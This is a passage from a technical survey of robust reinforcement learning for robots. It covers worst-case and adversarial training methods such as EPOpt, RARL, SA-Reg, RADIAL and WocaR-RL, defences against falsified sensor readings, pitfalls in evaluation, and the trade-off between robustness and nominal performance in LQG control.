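maximize over π: E[ J(π, ξ) | J(π, ξ) ≤ y ], where y is the return that a fraction q of draws fall below

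With q = 1 this is ordinary domain randomization, and as q shrinks it approaches training for the worst case. The algorithm differs from domain randomization only in that after running, say, 100 episodes, each with its own set of parameters, it updates the policy on just the 10 episodes with the lowest returns.

Starting with a small q made learning unstable, because a new policy needs some good episodes to learn what works. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore use all the episodes for the first few updates. Another weakness is that each set of parameters gets only one episode, so some episodes may be selected because an unlucky start or a random action lowered their return, not because their parameters were difficult.

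The EPOpt experiments used Hopper with different torso masses. Policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained using EPOpt with q = 0.1, on masses with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, hopped well at every mass tested, with almost no loss of performance.

EPOpt can also use data from the real machine to correct its distribution of parameters, giving more weight to candidate sets that better explain the recorded motion. Suppose torso masses of 5, 6 and 7 are initially equally likely, and the recorded hops are four times as probable with a mass of 7 as with either of the others. The probabilities then become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the next round of training concentrates on the heaviest robot. This can repair ranges that don't match the machine, provided the candidates include the right values.

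M2TD3, from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), aims at the worst case directly:

maximize over π the minimum over ξ in U of J(π, ξ)

M2TD3 trains a critic Q(s, a, ξ) that receives the physical parameters ξ along with the state and the action, because running the simulator at every ξ in the uncertainty set U would take far too long. The critic can estimate how the policy would perform with a different mass, for example, without a new simulation. Each update changes ξ in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate and changes the policy in the direction that raises it. The policy never receives ξ, so it can run on a real machine whose parameters are unknown.

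Finding the minimum is difficult because the critic's estimates may have several low points. M2TD3 therefore searches from several sets of parameters at once and replaces some of them during training. The result still depends on the critic, whose estimates may be wrong for conditions that were rare in training. Even so, M2TD3 ranked first for worst-case performance in Zouitine and colleagues' benchmark.

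### An opponent that applies forces

EPOpt and M2TD3 can vary only the simulator's parameters. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL, 2017) treats modelling errors as extra forces on the machine. For example, a trunk that is 1 kilogram heavier than its model behaves partly as if an extra 10 newtons were pulling it down. A second policy, the opponent, learns to apply such forces within a set limit. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the idea of an opponent that represents modelling errors goes back to Morimoto and Doya in 2005.

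With α for the opponent's policy, the objective is

maximize over π the minimum over α of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The opponent's reward is the negative of the controller's. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The algorithm freezes the controller, runs both policies together and updates the opponent to lower the return.
2. It freezes the opponent, runs both again and updates the controller to raise the return.

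This procedure can go round in circles. Suppose a robot can choose one of three stances and the opponent can push from either side, with these invented returns:

| Stance | Push from the left | Push from the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braced to the left | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Braced to the right | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Wide | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the opponent pushes from the left, the controller learns to brace to the left. When the opponent switches to the right, the controller learns to brace to the right. A wide stance performs best in the worst case, but it is never the best response to the current opponent, so a controller that fully adapts in every phase never finds it. Real updates are smaller, but they still move the controller toward the best response to the current opponent.

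*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), which introduced RAP, replaces the single opponent with a population. The controller maximizes its average return against all n opponents, while each opponent tries to minimize the return in its own episodes:

maximize over π: (1/n) × the sum of J(π, αᵢ) over the n opponents

With one opponent on each side, the wide stance wins by 70 to 60. Training against several opponents works only if they differ, since ten that all push from the left are no better than one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes a later method that also uses about ten opponents and shifts training toward the more damaging ones, within limits.

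### Keeping two-player training stable

Even when training doesn't cycle, each player's task changes whenever the other learns. A critic trained to predict returns against one version of the opponent is out of date once the opponent changes. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found such instability even in simple linear control problems.

UACER gives each player five critics in place of the usual two and combines their estimates:

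Q = mean + β × standard deviation

The weight β falls from 1 at the start of training to about 0.19 at the end. Early in training, the policy therefore favors actions on which the critics disagree, so it tries them and learns how well they work. Later it relies mostly on the critics' mean estimate, which is steadier than any single estimate. Ordinary SAC uses the lower of two estimates, which the researchers found too pessimistic under attack. Using more than five critics brought little further gain.

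They measured stability as the average percentage drop in performance from one test to the next. Lower figures are better.

| Task | SAC, no opponent | RARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole, with rare rewards | 60.5 | 56.4 | 17.4 |
| Two-legged walker, running | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| One-legged hopper | 33.4 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| HalfCheetah-style runner | 4.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

UACER is steadier than RARL on the first three tasks. However, SAC has no opponent and is just as unsteady as RARL on the pole and the hopper, so most of the instability there probably comes from the task itself. Adding an opponent clearly raises the average drop only on the last task, and UACER does not reduce the drop there.

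The results against new opponents are stronger. The researchers froze each finished policy and trained a new opponent against it. On the pole task, UACER had a return of 335, while the best older method had 111. On the hopper, the returns were 97 and 15.

### Opponents that make the task impossible

An opponent can also be too strong for the controller to learn from. If the opponent may push with 500 newtons and no policy can stay upright under that force, every policy has the same worst-case return, so worst-case return can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones during training. The same problem occurs temporarily when the opponent learns faster than the controller and knocks the robot over in every episode.

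Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, observed this in a simulated walker. Under ordinary adversarial training, it spent much of its time low, tilted and barely moving. Their method, RACER, changes the opponent's reward to

−(r + R(s))

where r is the controller's reward and R(s) is a risk score that grows as the robot gets closer to falling. Suppose the walker earns 0.9 when it runs well, 0.4 when it is upright but slow, and 0.1 when it has collapsed, with a risk score of 0.8 only in the last case. The opponent then gets −0.9, −0.4 and −0.9. It gains nothing by knocking the walker down and does best by slowing it, which leaves the controller in a position to learn. When the researchers reversed the rule and made the opponent stronger in risky states, training became much less stable.

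RACER also adds a penalty when SAC's two critics disagree, but the penalty's effect is hard to judge. On the walker, the final score was 214 without the penalty, 264 with a weight of 0.0001, 205 with 0.001 and 216 with 0.01. The standard deviation between seeds was around 50, so the higher score at 0.0001 may be partly due to chance.

RACER and UACER share two test tasks, and their papers give identical figures for the older methods, which suggests that their results are comparable. QARL, which both build on, starts with an opponent that acts partly at random and makes it more rational as training goes on. The table gives returns against a freshly trained opponent, over five seeds.

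| Method | Walker | Runner |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |
| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |

The newer method, RACER, does no better than UACER, and the RACER paper does not compare the two. The UACER paper labels the spreads as standard errors, while the RACER paper labels the same numbers as standard deviations. UACER's lead over QARL on the walker is clear if they are standard deviations but borderline if they are standard errors. The differences on the runner are too small to establish a ranking either way. On a fourth RACER task, balancing a pole, RACER's return of 498.5 equals that of SAC trained without an opponent.

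*Taming the Adversary* limits the opponent in another way, by scoring it on the ratio of the damage it causes to the squared size of its disturbances. A larger disturbance raises the score only if the damage grows faster than the square of the disturbance's size. If a push of size 1 causes 10 units of damage and a push of size 2 causes 30, the ratios are 10 and 7.5, so the smaller push scores higher.

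Feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR), a method from 2022, restricts the opponent to conditions in which some policy could reach a benchmark return. For example, if the best possible returns under pushes of 100, 200 and 300 newtons are 95, 70 and 20, and the benchmark is 50, the opponent may use only the first two pushes. The designer has to choose a benchmark instead of guessing the right force limit, and estimating the best possible return takes extra training. Reward-preserving attacks, proposed in January 2026, apply a similar idea state by state. They adjust the strength of the attack so that the controller can still achieve a set share of the return, which permits a stronger attack on a robot with both feet planted than on one that is stumbling.

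### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs from the simulator | Computing | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Parameters that can change between episodes | Lowest; the puck policy took about 8 hours on 100 processor cores | High return in simulation but not on the machine, or a robot that barely moves |
| Automatic widening | The same, plus repeated tests at the edges | About two weeks to several months for the robot hand | A range stops growing before it reaches the measured value |
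| RMA | The same, plus the true parameters as an input in training | 27 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor | Falls soon after the floor or load changes |
| EPOpt | The same as domain randomization | Ten simulated episodes for each one used, if q = 0.1 | No progress in the first updates |
| M2TD3 | The true parameters as an input to the critic | A search over parameters at every update | A grid test finds much worse conditions than the critic predicted |
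| RARL and RAP | A way to apply forces to the body | One extra policy for each opponent | Returns rise and fall in cycles, or a new opponent wins easily |
| UACER | The same as RARL | Five critics for each player, which can run in parallel | The critics still disagree widely late in training |
| RACER | The same, plus a measure of how close the robot is to falling | Little more than RARL | The opponent hardly disturbs the robot |
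| FARR | A way to estimate the best possible return in each condition | Extra training to make that estimate | The opponent settles on trivial disturbances |

Domain randomization over measured ranges is the sensible first choice because it takes little compute and provides a baseline for the other methods. If the resulting policy performs poorly at a few parameter combinations in a grid test, EPOpt or M2TD3 can direct training toward them. An opponent is more useful when failures depend on the timing of a push, because randomly timed pushes rarely trigger them. The opponent can be limited to occasional actions, as it was when Shi and colleagues retrained their quadruped.

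## Training against false observations

An opponent can also falsify the readings that a policy trains on, without touching the machine. Designers have two ways to prepare a policy for this. Regularization adds a penalty to the training loss when a small change in the policy's input could change its action:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Attack-driven training instead uses episodes in which a learned attacker supplies the policy's readings.

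Regularization uses the episodes that ordinary training already collects. Attack-driven training also has to train the attacker, which doubles the computation and the number of simulated steps, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022).

### Why steadier actions protect the return

Let π be the policy with correct readings, and π_wc the same policy when the strongest attacker within the budget ε chooses its readings. A bound on J(π) − J(π_wc), the discounted return lost to that attacker, justifies the penalty. The bound uses the total variation distance D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If a false reading changes the chances of stepping left and right from 90 and 10 percent to 70 and 30 percent, D is 0.2.

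Such a change can lower the return in two ways. Let max|R| be the size of the largest reward for one step. The expected reward for the step itself drops by at most 2 max|R| D. Discounted steps have a total weight of 1/(1 − γ), so these drops add up to at most 2 max|R| D/(1 − γ). The changed actions also lead the machine into different states, which can cost up to another 2γ max|R| D/(1 − γ)². Together this gives

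J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ α E[D], with α = 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)²

where E[D] is the average distance over the states that the undisturbed policy visits.

This form comes from Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They corrected the constant published by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, which lacked a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. They also replaced the largest distance in any state with the average distance, which is what training programs reduce.

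With γ = 0.99, α is 20,000 times the largest reward, compared with 19,802 before the correction. Like the older version, the bound guarantees something only if the action probabilities hardly change, with E[D] below 0.01. For a single command drawn from a normal distribution, false readings must move the average command by no more than about a fortieth of its standard deviation. Many controllers stop randomizing their commands after training and always send the average one. Any change in that command then makes D equal to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is useful as a guide to what training should reduce, but it gives little information about how a finished controller will perform under attack.

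### Three penalties

SA-Reg, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, penalizes any change that false readings cause in the policy's action. For each recorded state, it uses the MAD attack's search to find the false reading that changes the policy's average action most, and adds the squared size of that change to the loss.

SA-Reg can search for the largest change in the network's output with several noisy gradient steps, but these may miss it. It can also calculate a range that contains every output the network could produce within the budget, which usually overestimates the change. In the toy model of a leaning robot, where the command is −k times the measured lean, the penalty is proportional to k². It is nearly six times as large for k = 1.2 as for k = 0.5, so SA-Reg encourages gentler reactions. Giving the penalty too much weight can ruin the gait. On Hopper, the policy trained with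 the heaviest penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2021 had an undisturbed return of 1,436, compared with 3,705 for a policy trained with a more suitable weight.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes RADIAL, which penalizes only harmful changes in the policy's actions. The method uses each recorded action's advantage, which is the return it brings beyond what the policy would achieve on average from that state. RADIAL takes the lowest probability that the policy could give the action under any permitted false reading if the advantage is positive, and the highest if it is negative. It then computes PPO's usual loss with these pessimistic probabilities and mixes the result with the ordinary loss. For example, if the policy takes a good action 60 percent of the time but a false reading could reduce this to 40 percent,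 the pessimistic part of the loss uses 40 percent. A false reading that replaces one good action with an equally good one adds almost nothing to the penalty.

Neither penalty looks far ahead, and a small change in action can still be disastrous in the wrong place. Suppose a robot can walk along a ledge or a metre away from it, with these invented values for the next state:

| Path | Value as intended | Value after the worst false reading |
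|---|---|---|
| Along the ledge | 90 | 0 |
| A metre away | 80 | 78 |

WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, trains a second critic to recognize this danger. The critic learns the value of an action when an attacker will choose every later reading:

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ r + γ × min over a′ of Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

The minimum covers only the actions that a false reading could provoke in the next state s′. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the ordinary critic gives the ledge 90.1 and the safer path 80.2, while the worst-case critic gives them 1 and 78.2. The policy's loss favors actions that both critics rate highly. WocaR-RL calculates from the network itself the range of actions that a false reading could provoke, so it needs no attacker and no extra episodes. It also penalizes changed actions, with more weight on states where the choice of action matters most.

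### Training under a learned attacker

The earliest attack-driven methods used weak attackers and performed poorly. In 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary PPO had an undisturbed return of 3,168 on Hopper. Training with a critic-based attack in half of the steps reduced this return to 174, and training with the attack in every step reduced it to 6.

Alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA, uses the stronger SA-RL attacker and keeps training it along with the policy. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2021. The program repeats two steps:

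1. It freezes the attacker and runs the policy on false readings. It records those readings with the resulting commands and rewards, and updates the policy with PPO.
2. It freezes the policy, runs both again and updates the attacker with PPO to lower the policy's return.

Both the policy and its value function learn from the false readings. Performance was worse when both were trained on the true states instead. When readings were delayed, training the value function on true states clearly improved performance, but the policy still trained on the delayed readings it would have in use.

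A policy that may receive false readings benefits from a memory. Suppose an attacker can shift the measured lean by up to 0.05. A reading of 0.10 then fits any true lean from 0.05 to 0.15, and a policy without a memory must react to all of them the same way. Earlier readings and commands can rule out part of that range. Formally, the policy's task under a fixed attacker is a partially observable decision process, and the best policy for such a process generally depends on earlier readings and commands as well as the latest reading. An opponent that only pushes the robot doesn't create this problem, because the latest reading remains correct.

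In the small grid world where an attacker could repeatedly lead the best ordinary policy into a trap, a policy with eight memory states earned almost the full reward. On four simulated bodies, ATLA had a higher return under the strongest attack with a recurrent network than without one. On Walker2d, for example, its return was 3,219 with the recurrent network and 2,213 without it. A recurrent network trained without an attacker didn't reliably help, as it did slightly better than plain PPO on Ant and slightly worse on HalfCheetah.

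### Why the penalties combine

Several researchers had noticed that adding SA-Reg to another defence makes it stronger. Andam and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason. For RADIAL they derive

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + α′ E[D], with α′ = 2γ max|A| / (1 − γ)²

Here A is the advantage, s is a state that the undisturbed policy visits, and a is an action that the attacker provokes. The first part, RADIAL's penalty, measures how bad the provoked actions are in those states. But an attack also leads the machine into unfamiliar states, where those advantages no longer apply. The E[D] part, SA-Reg's penalty, limits this effect, because a policy whose actions hardly change visits nearly the same states.

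Their formula for WocaR-RL explains less:

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −E[A_wc(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2α E[D]

A_wc is the advantage under attack, and the actions now come from the undisturbed policy. By a standard identity that Andam and colleagues also use, E[A_wc]/(1 − γ) equals the loss J(π) − J(π_wc). The formula therefore bounds the loss by 2α E[D] minus the loss, which is SA-Reg's bound rearranged. A simpler explanation is that SA-Reg limits how far a false reading can move the action, while the worst-case critic steers the machine to states where such a movement does little harm.

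### Learning the weight

Designers usually try several values of λ and keep each one fixed throughout training. Andam and colleagues instead treat robustness as a constraint. The policy maximizes its return on the condition that the loss under attack stays within a limit Δ, which they set to a share η of the current return. After each batch of episodes, the program compares Δ with C, an estimate of the loss from one of the bounds, and adjusts the weight:

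λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ))

With a step size ν of 0.001 and a limit of 20, an estimate of 120 raises λ by 0.1 and an estimate of 10 lowers it by 0.01. The method is called RaC-SA when C comes from SA-Reg's bound and RaC-Radial when C comes from RADIAL's. A third version, RaC-Mono, uses the worst-case critic and requires that the return under attack not drop from one update to the next. All three omit the part of each bound that concerns the change from the old policy to the new one, since PPO's clipping already limits that change. The program also rescales the gradients so that robustness and return influence the policy equally when λ = 1.

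The bound is so loose that it is unclear how much the program learns about λ. If a policy earns the largest possible reward at every step, its discounted return is 100 times that reward. With η = 20 percent, Δ is then 20 times the reward, and RaC-SA meets the constraint only if E[D] is at most 0.001. Otherwise λ keeps rising until it reaches a maximum set by the designer. Andam and colleagues tried maximum values from 0.05 to 1, so choosing the maximum may have been much like choosing a fixed λ.

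The tolerance η also needs tuning. Under Robust Sarsa (RS), RaC-Radial's return on HalfCheetah was 888 with η = 10 percent, 4,680 with 20 percent and 3,769 with 50 percent. Across tasks, 20 percent was the most consistent choice.

### Results under a large set of attackers

Andam and colleagues trained every method for two million steps with the same small network. They then tested the selected policy for each method and task against 2,328 attackers: 432 for RS, 600 for SA-RL and 1,296 for PA-AD. The attackers differed in settings and seeds, and each ran for 1,000 episodes. Earlier tests had used 30 to 216 attackers. Training a policy took two to three hours, while attacking it took about 1,400 processor-hours.

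On HalfCheetah, with ε = 0.15, the returns were:

| Method | Undisturbed | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4786 | 4397 | 4469 | 4458 |
| RaC-Mono | 5335 | 4670 | 4698 | 4872 |
| RADIAL | 4054 | 4028 | 4037 | 4033 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5272 | 4614 | 4620 | 4780 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 | 4681 | 3728 | 4510 |
| SA-Reg | 4903 | 3796 | 3940 | 3797 |
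| RaC-SA | 4983 | 4802 | 4818 | 4831 |

RaC-SA loses less than 4 percent of its return under every attack, but its undisturbed return is 16 percent below that of RaC-Radial. RADIAL loses only about 1 percent, but its undisturbed return is the lowest. Andam and colleagues define WocaR-RL by the worst-case critic's loss alone, so its collapse is not a fair test of the published method. The version with SA-Reg is closer to what Liang and colleagues proposed.

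Hopper, with ε = 0.075, remains fragile whatever the method:

| Method | Undisturbed | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 3317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 3147 | 1151 | 1280 | 1218 |
| RaC-Mono | 2782 | 1157 | 1217 | 1367 |
| RADIAL | 3487 | 859 | 888 | 937 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 2877 | 1057 | 1054 | 1054 |
| RaC-Radial | 2617 | 1526 | 1487 | 1525 |
| SA-Reg | 3555 | 1363 | 1129 | 1141 |
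| RaC-SA | 2276 | 1227 | 1074 | 1112 |

RaC-Radial is the most robust policy here, but its undisturbed return is 26 percent lower than SA-Reg's, and its lowest return under attack is only about 360 points higher. RaC-SA's undisturbed return is even lower than RaC-Radial's, and it is slightly less robust than SA-Reg with a fixed weight.

The largest differences are on Walker2d, with ε = 0.05:

| Method | Undisturbed | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
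|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 6403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4800 | 4444 | 4470 | 4466 |
| RaC-Mono | 4434 | 2667 | 3108 | 1603 |
| RADIAL | 3114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 4588 | 4134 | 4118 | 3977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5585 | 4849 | 4845 | 4644 |
| SA-Reg | 6129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| RaC-SA | 5763 | 4858 | 3866 | 4338 |

The case for combining penalties is strong, because adding SA-Reg to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the return in all 18 comparisons under attack. It lowered the undisturbed return by 5 to 25 percent in four of six cases and raised it in the other two, both with RADIAL. The comparison doesn't include a plain PPO policy, so it doesn't show how much each defence lowers the undisturbed return relative to no defence.

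The evidence for a learned weight is less clear. These returns are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes, so they can hide falls. RaC-Radial's return of 4,849 on Walker2d under RS has a standard deviation of 2,002. A policy that earned 5,000 in four fifths of its episodes and nothing in the rest would have nearly the same results, with an interquartile mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000. WocaR-RL with SA-Reg has a slightly lower return under RS, but its standard deviation is 842, and it is below 200 under the other two attacks. WocaR-RL with SA-Reg may therefore be the better choice for a robot that must not fall.

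### How a defence can look better than it is

Attackers trained too briefly or with poor settings make any policy look robust. The clearest sign of this is that the return keeps dropping when the tester trains the attacker for longer or tries other seeds. Another is that a simpler attack does more damage. SA-RL can in principle find the strongest attack, yet RS produced the lowest return in 13 of the 24 rows above, although often by a small margin. Even 600 SA-RL attackers therefore often missed the strongest attack.

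An attack that raises the return is also suspect. Oikarinen and colleagues saw returns rise in several video games, where the attack changed the policy's actions without trying to make them worse. Their tests of RADIAL on simulated bodies used only MAD, which is often weak. On Walker2d, RADIAL scored 5,252 points without an attack and 4,475 under MAD with ε = 0.075. In Andam and colleagues' tests, its score fell from 3,114 to 543 under RS, even with a smaller ε. Part of the difference may be because Oikarinen and colleagues trained for twice as many steps.

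Masked gradients cause a different error. Many attacks use the network's gradients, and some defences make those gradients useless without making the policy less sensitive. If a controller rounds each reading to the nearest tenth before using it, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show an attacker which way to change the reading, but a change from 0.149 to 0.151 still changes the command. Schott and colleagues report that defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the smooth output probabilities of the first, is similarly vulnerable to attacks that use no gradients.

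A tester can detect gradient masking by running SA-RL, an attack that needs no gradients. If SA-RL does far more damage than the gradient attacks, their failure is only weak evidence that the policy is robust. The tester can also raise the attack budget until the readings are nearly meaningless. If a gradient attack still has no effect on a policy that depends on those readings, the attack is broken.

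Selecting a policy on the test attack inflates its score, as tuning on any other test disturbance does. This overfitting shows when the policy's return drops under a kind of attack not used in training or selection. Liang and colleagues suspect it in a Walker2d policy that trained against the PA-AD attacker and learned to hop on one leg, whereas their own policy lowered its body.

Andam and colleagues disclose that they chose policies with good returns without disturbances, discarded those that did badly against 40 RS attackers, ran the full set of attacks on the rest and reported the best result. The tolerance η in their main results is also the one with the highest return under RS on each task. If they tried every combination of the settings they list, RaC-SA had about six times as many candidates as SA-Reg, so it had more chances of a lucky result. A fairer test would attack each chosen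 policy again with newly trained attackers and compare several training runs per method.

The share of its return that a policy keeps under attack is misleading here too. Under the strongest attack in the same tests, the Hopper policy with an undisturbed return of 6 kept about 59 percent of it, while ordinary PPO kept 23 percent of its undisturbed return of 3,168.

### Random noise and changed dynamics

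An attacker could choose any random error within the budget, so a policy that withstands the attacker should also withstand random errors. In 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, random noise left SA-Reg's return on Hopper unchanged at about 3,700 and lowered plain PPO's from 3,168 to 2,915. But in their 2021 paper, a similar SA-Reg policy's return dropped from 3,705 to 2,710, so training against an attacker doesn't guarantee protection from random noise.

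The budget ε also has to match the sensor, because normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of ε exceeds it in about a third of readings. For a robot that nobody is likely to attack, adding measured noise and offsets to the readings in training takes less computation and is a sensible first step.

None of these methods prepares a policy for a machine that responds differently to the same command. Oikarinen and colleagues say that RADIAL does not address changed conditions. A penalty on changed actions could even make a policy handle such a machine less well. Suppose the motors in the toy model lose half their strength and a push creates a lean of 1. Two steps later, the lean is 0.16 under the rule with a gain of 1.2 and 0.56 under the gentler rule with a gain of 0.5.

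In RobustRLlib's Hopper tests, even ATLA combined with SA-Reg did worse than domain randomization under changed dynamics. A robot that faces both false readings and changed dynamics needs training for each. After that training, the designer should repeat the grid test over mass, friction and motor strength, in case the SA-Reg penalty has made the policy respond too weakly for the robot to recover.

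## What robustness costs in ordinary performance

A policy that withstands disturbances often earns a lower return than an ordinary policy when nothing is wrong. Part of this loss can come from the control problem itself, because the behaviour that works best in normal conditions may also be fragile, and no algorithm can remove that part. Part can come from an uncertainty set that includes conditions the machine will never meet. Better measurements can narrow the set. The rest comes from training, when a policy exists that does well both with and without disturbances but the algorithm fails to find it. Better training can find a better policy in that case.

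### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is for machines with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. It minimizes the average of a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. A Kalman filter estimates the machine's state from noisy readings, and the controller multiplies that estimate by fixed gains to get the command.

If the controller receives the exact state and needs no filter, the control rule has a guaranteed safety margin. The loop stays stable even if the motors respond with only half their expected strength, or with far more than expected. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that the complete controller, which includes the filter, has no guaranteed margins.

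He proved this with a machine that has two state variables, one command u and one reading y:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w, y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance, v is sensor noise, and m is the motor's actual strength divided by its strength in the model. The filter assumes m = 1. The optimal rule multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f. The filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the actual and the predicted reading. One condition for stability is

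1 + (1 − m)fd > 0

With f = d = 10, this requires m to be below 1.01. A controller that is optimal for the model therefore becomes unstable if the motor is slightly more than 1 percent stronger than modeled. The other stability conditions require m to be above about 0.93. If the controller used the exact state instead of the filter's estimate, the same gain f would keep the loop stable for any m above 0.2. The filter predicts the motion using the wrong motor strength, and the large gains amplify the resulting error.

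The LQG controller has the lowest possible cost in normal operation (nominal cost), so any other controller with a wider margin has a higher nominal cost. The table shows the effect of weakening the filter's corrections while f stays at 10. Costs are scaled so that the LQG controller's nominal cost is 100.

| Filter gain d | Extra motor strength tolerated | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 percent | 100 |
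| 8 | 1.25 percent | 102 |
| 5 | 2.0 percent | 126 |
| 3 | 3.3 percent | 253 |

Adding a little robustness margin barely reduces ordinary performance, because performance changes slowly near an optimum, but each further increase reduces it more. Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality to gain robustness. Like optimal filter design, reinforcement learning that maximizes nominal return doesn't reward a policy for having a margin.

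### How the price depends on the machine

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, calculated the price of robustness for linear machines whose state the controller knows exactly. Their machine follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ + δₜ

where w is random noise and an opponent chooses δ to raise the cost. The opponent pays a penalty of γ² times the squared size of δ, so a small γ makes it strong. As γ grows, the robust controller approaches the ordinary one.

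In the toy model of a leaning robot, A and B are both 1. Suppose the cost is the squared lean plus the squared command, and the noise has a variance of 1. The equations then give these results, where the gain is the factor by which the controller multiplies the lean:

| Opponent | Gain | Cost with random noise | Cost of a constant push of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
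| Weak (γ = 4) | 0.647 | 1.621 | 3.386 |
| Strong (γ = 2) | 0.758 | 1.673 | 2.739 |
| Strongest that any controller can handle (γ near 1.41) | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

For this robot, a constant push does at least as much damage as any other disturbance of the same average power. Preparing the controller for the strong opponent raises the nominal cost by 3 percent and lowers the cost of the push by 24 percent. Preparing it for the strongest opponent raises the nominal cost by 24 percent and lowers the cost of the push by 45 percent.

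The robust controller here, which is protected against pushes, reacts more strongly than the ordinary one, whereas the SA-Reg penalty, which protects against false readings, favors gentler reactions. Protection against pushes can therefore make a controller more sensitive to noise and delay. A designer who looks only at nominal return will miss this drawback.

Lee and colleagues prove that the extra nominal cost shrinks as 1/γ⁴ once γ is large, so doubling γ eventually divides it by 16. It also depends on two properties of the machine:

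- **How well commands can move it.** The upper bound on the extra cost is proportional to 1/ν, where ν measures the effect of commands on the part of the state that they influence least.
- **How far disturbances can move it.** The lower bound is proportional to η², where η measures the largest motion that disturbances can build up under the ordinary controller.

One test of the effect of ν used a simple machine whose command changes its speed, and whose speed changes its position. When speed had little effect on position, the command had little control over position, and the robust and ordinary controllers performed very differently. The gap in performance shrank steadily as speed's effect on position grew. The bounds contain large constants, so they are better for comparing machines than for predicting the loss of performance on any one of them.

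*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to noisy sensor readings. In that setting, the loss in ordinary performance also depends on how well the readings reveal the state. In the paper's simulations, weak control and uninformative readings together made the trade-off more severe. A stronger motor or an additional sensor may therefore reduce the loss when no change to the training can.

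### Protection against conditions that never occur

A robust policy can also lose performance because its designer trained it for the wrong conditions. Suppose a policy trained with pushes of up to 100 newtons has a nominal return of 95, and one trained with pushes of up to 200 newtons has a nominal return of 80. If the robot never meets a push above 90 newtons, the second policy may give up 15 points of return without any benefit.

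The designer can check this by testing both policies with pushes of up to 90 newtons. If the second policy's worst-case return in that range is no better, the wider set gave no useful protection. If it is better, the second policy gave up some of the 15 points in exchange for real robustness.

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, propose considering nominal and worst-case performance together to avoid overly conservative policies. A policy is efficient if no other policy improves one of these without worsening the other. When only the rewards are uncertain, their method computes the whole set of efficient policies. When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the best compromise may depend on history as well as the present state, and finding it is intractable in general.

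The uncertainty in controlling a robot is mostly about its dynamics, which is the harder case. In practice, the designer can only approximate the efficient set, meaning the policies that can't be made more robust without losing ordinary performance, by training several policies and comparing them.

### Losses that come from training

Training against false readings can greatly reduce ordinary performance. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with adversarial training, in which PPO maximizes the return under the strongest attack it can find. As before, each result is for one median policy per task, and the worst attacked return is the lowest under the same six attacks.

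| Task | Nominal, ordinary | Nominal, adversarial | Loss | Worst attacked, ordinary | Worst attacked, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | 32 percent | 79 | 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | 55 percent | 336 | 1270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | 72 percent | −213 | 1079 |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | 68 percent | −3107 | 1648 |

The paper gives the loss on Walker2d as 56 percent, but the returns it reports give 55 percent. Adversarial training raised the lowest return under attack on every task, but none of the resulting policies performed well. The Ant policy kept 96 percent of its return under attack mainly because its return was already so low without one.

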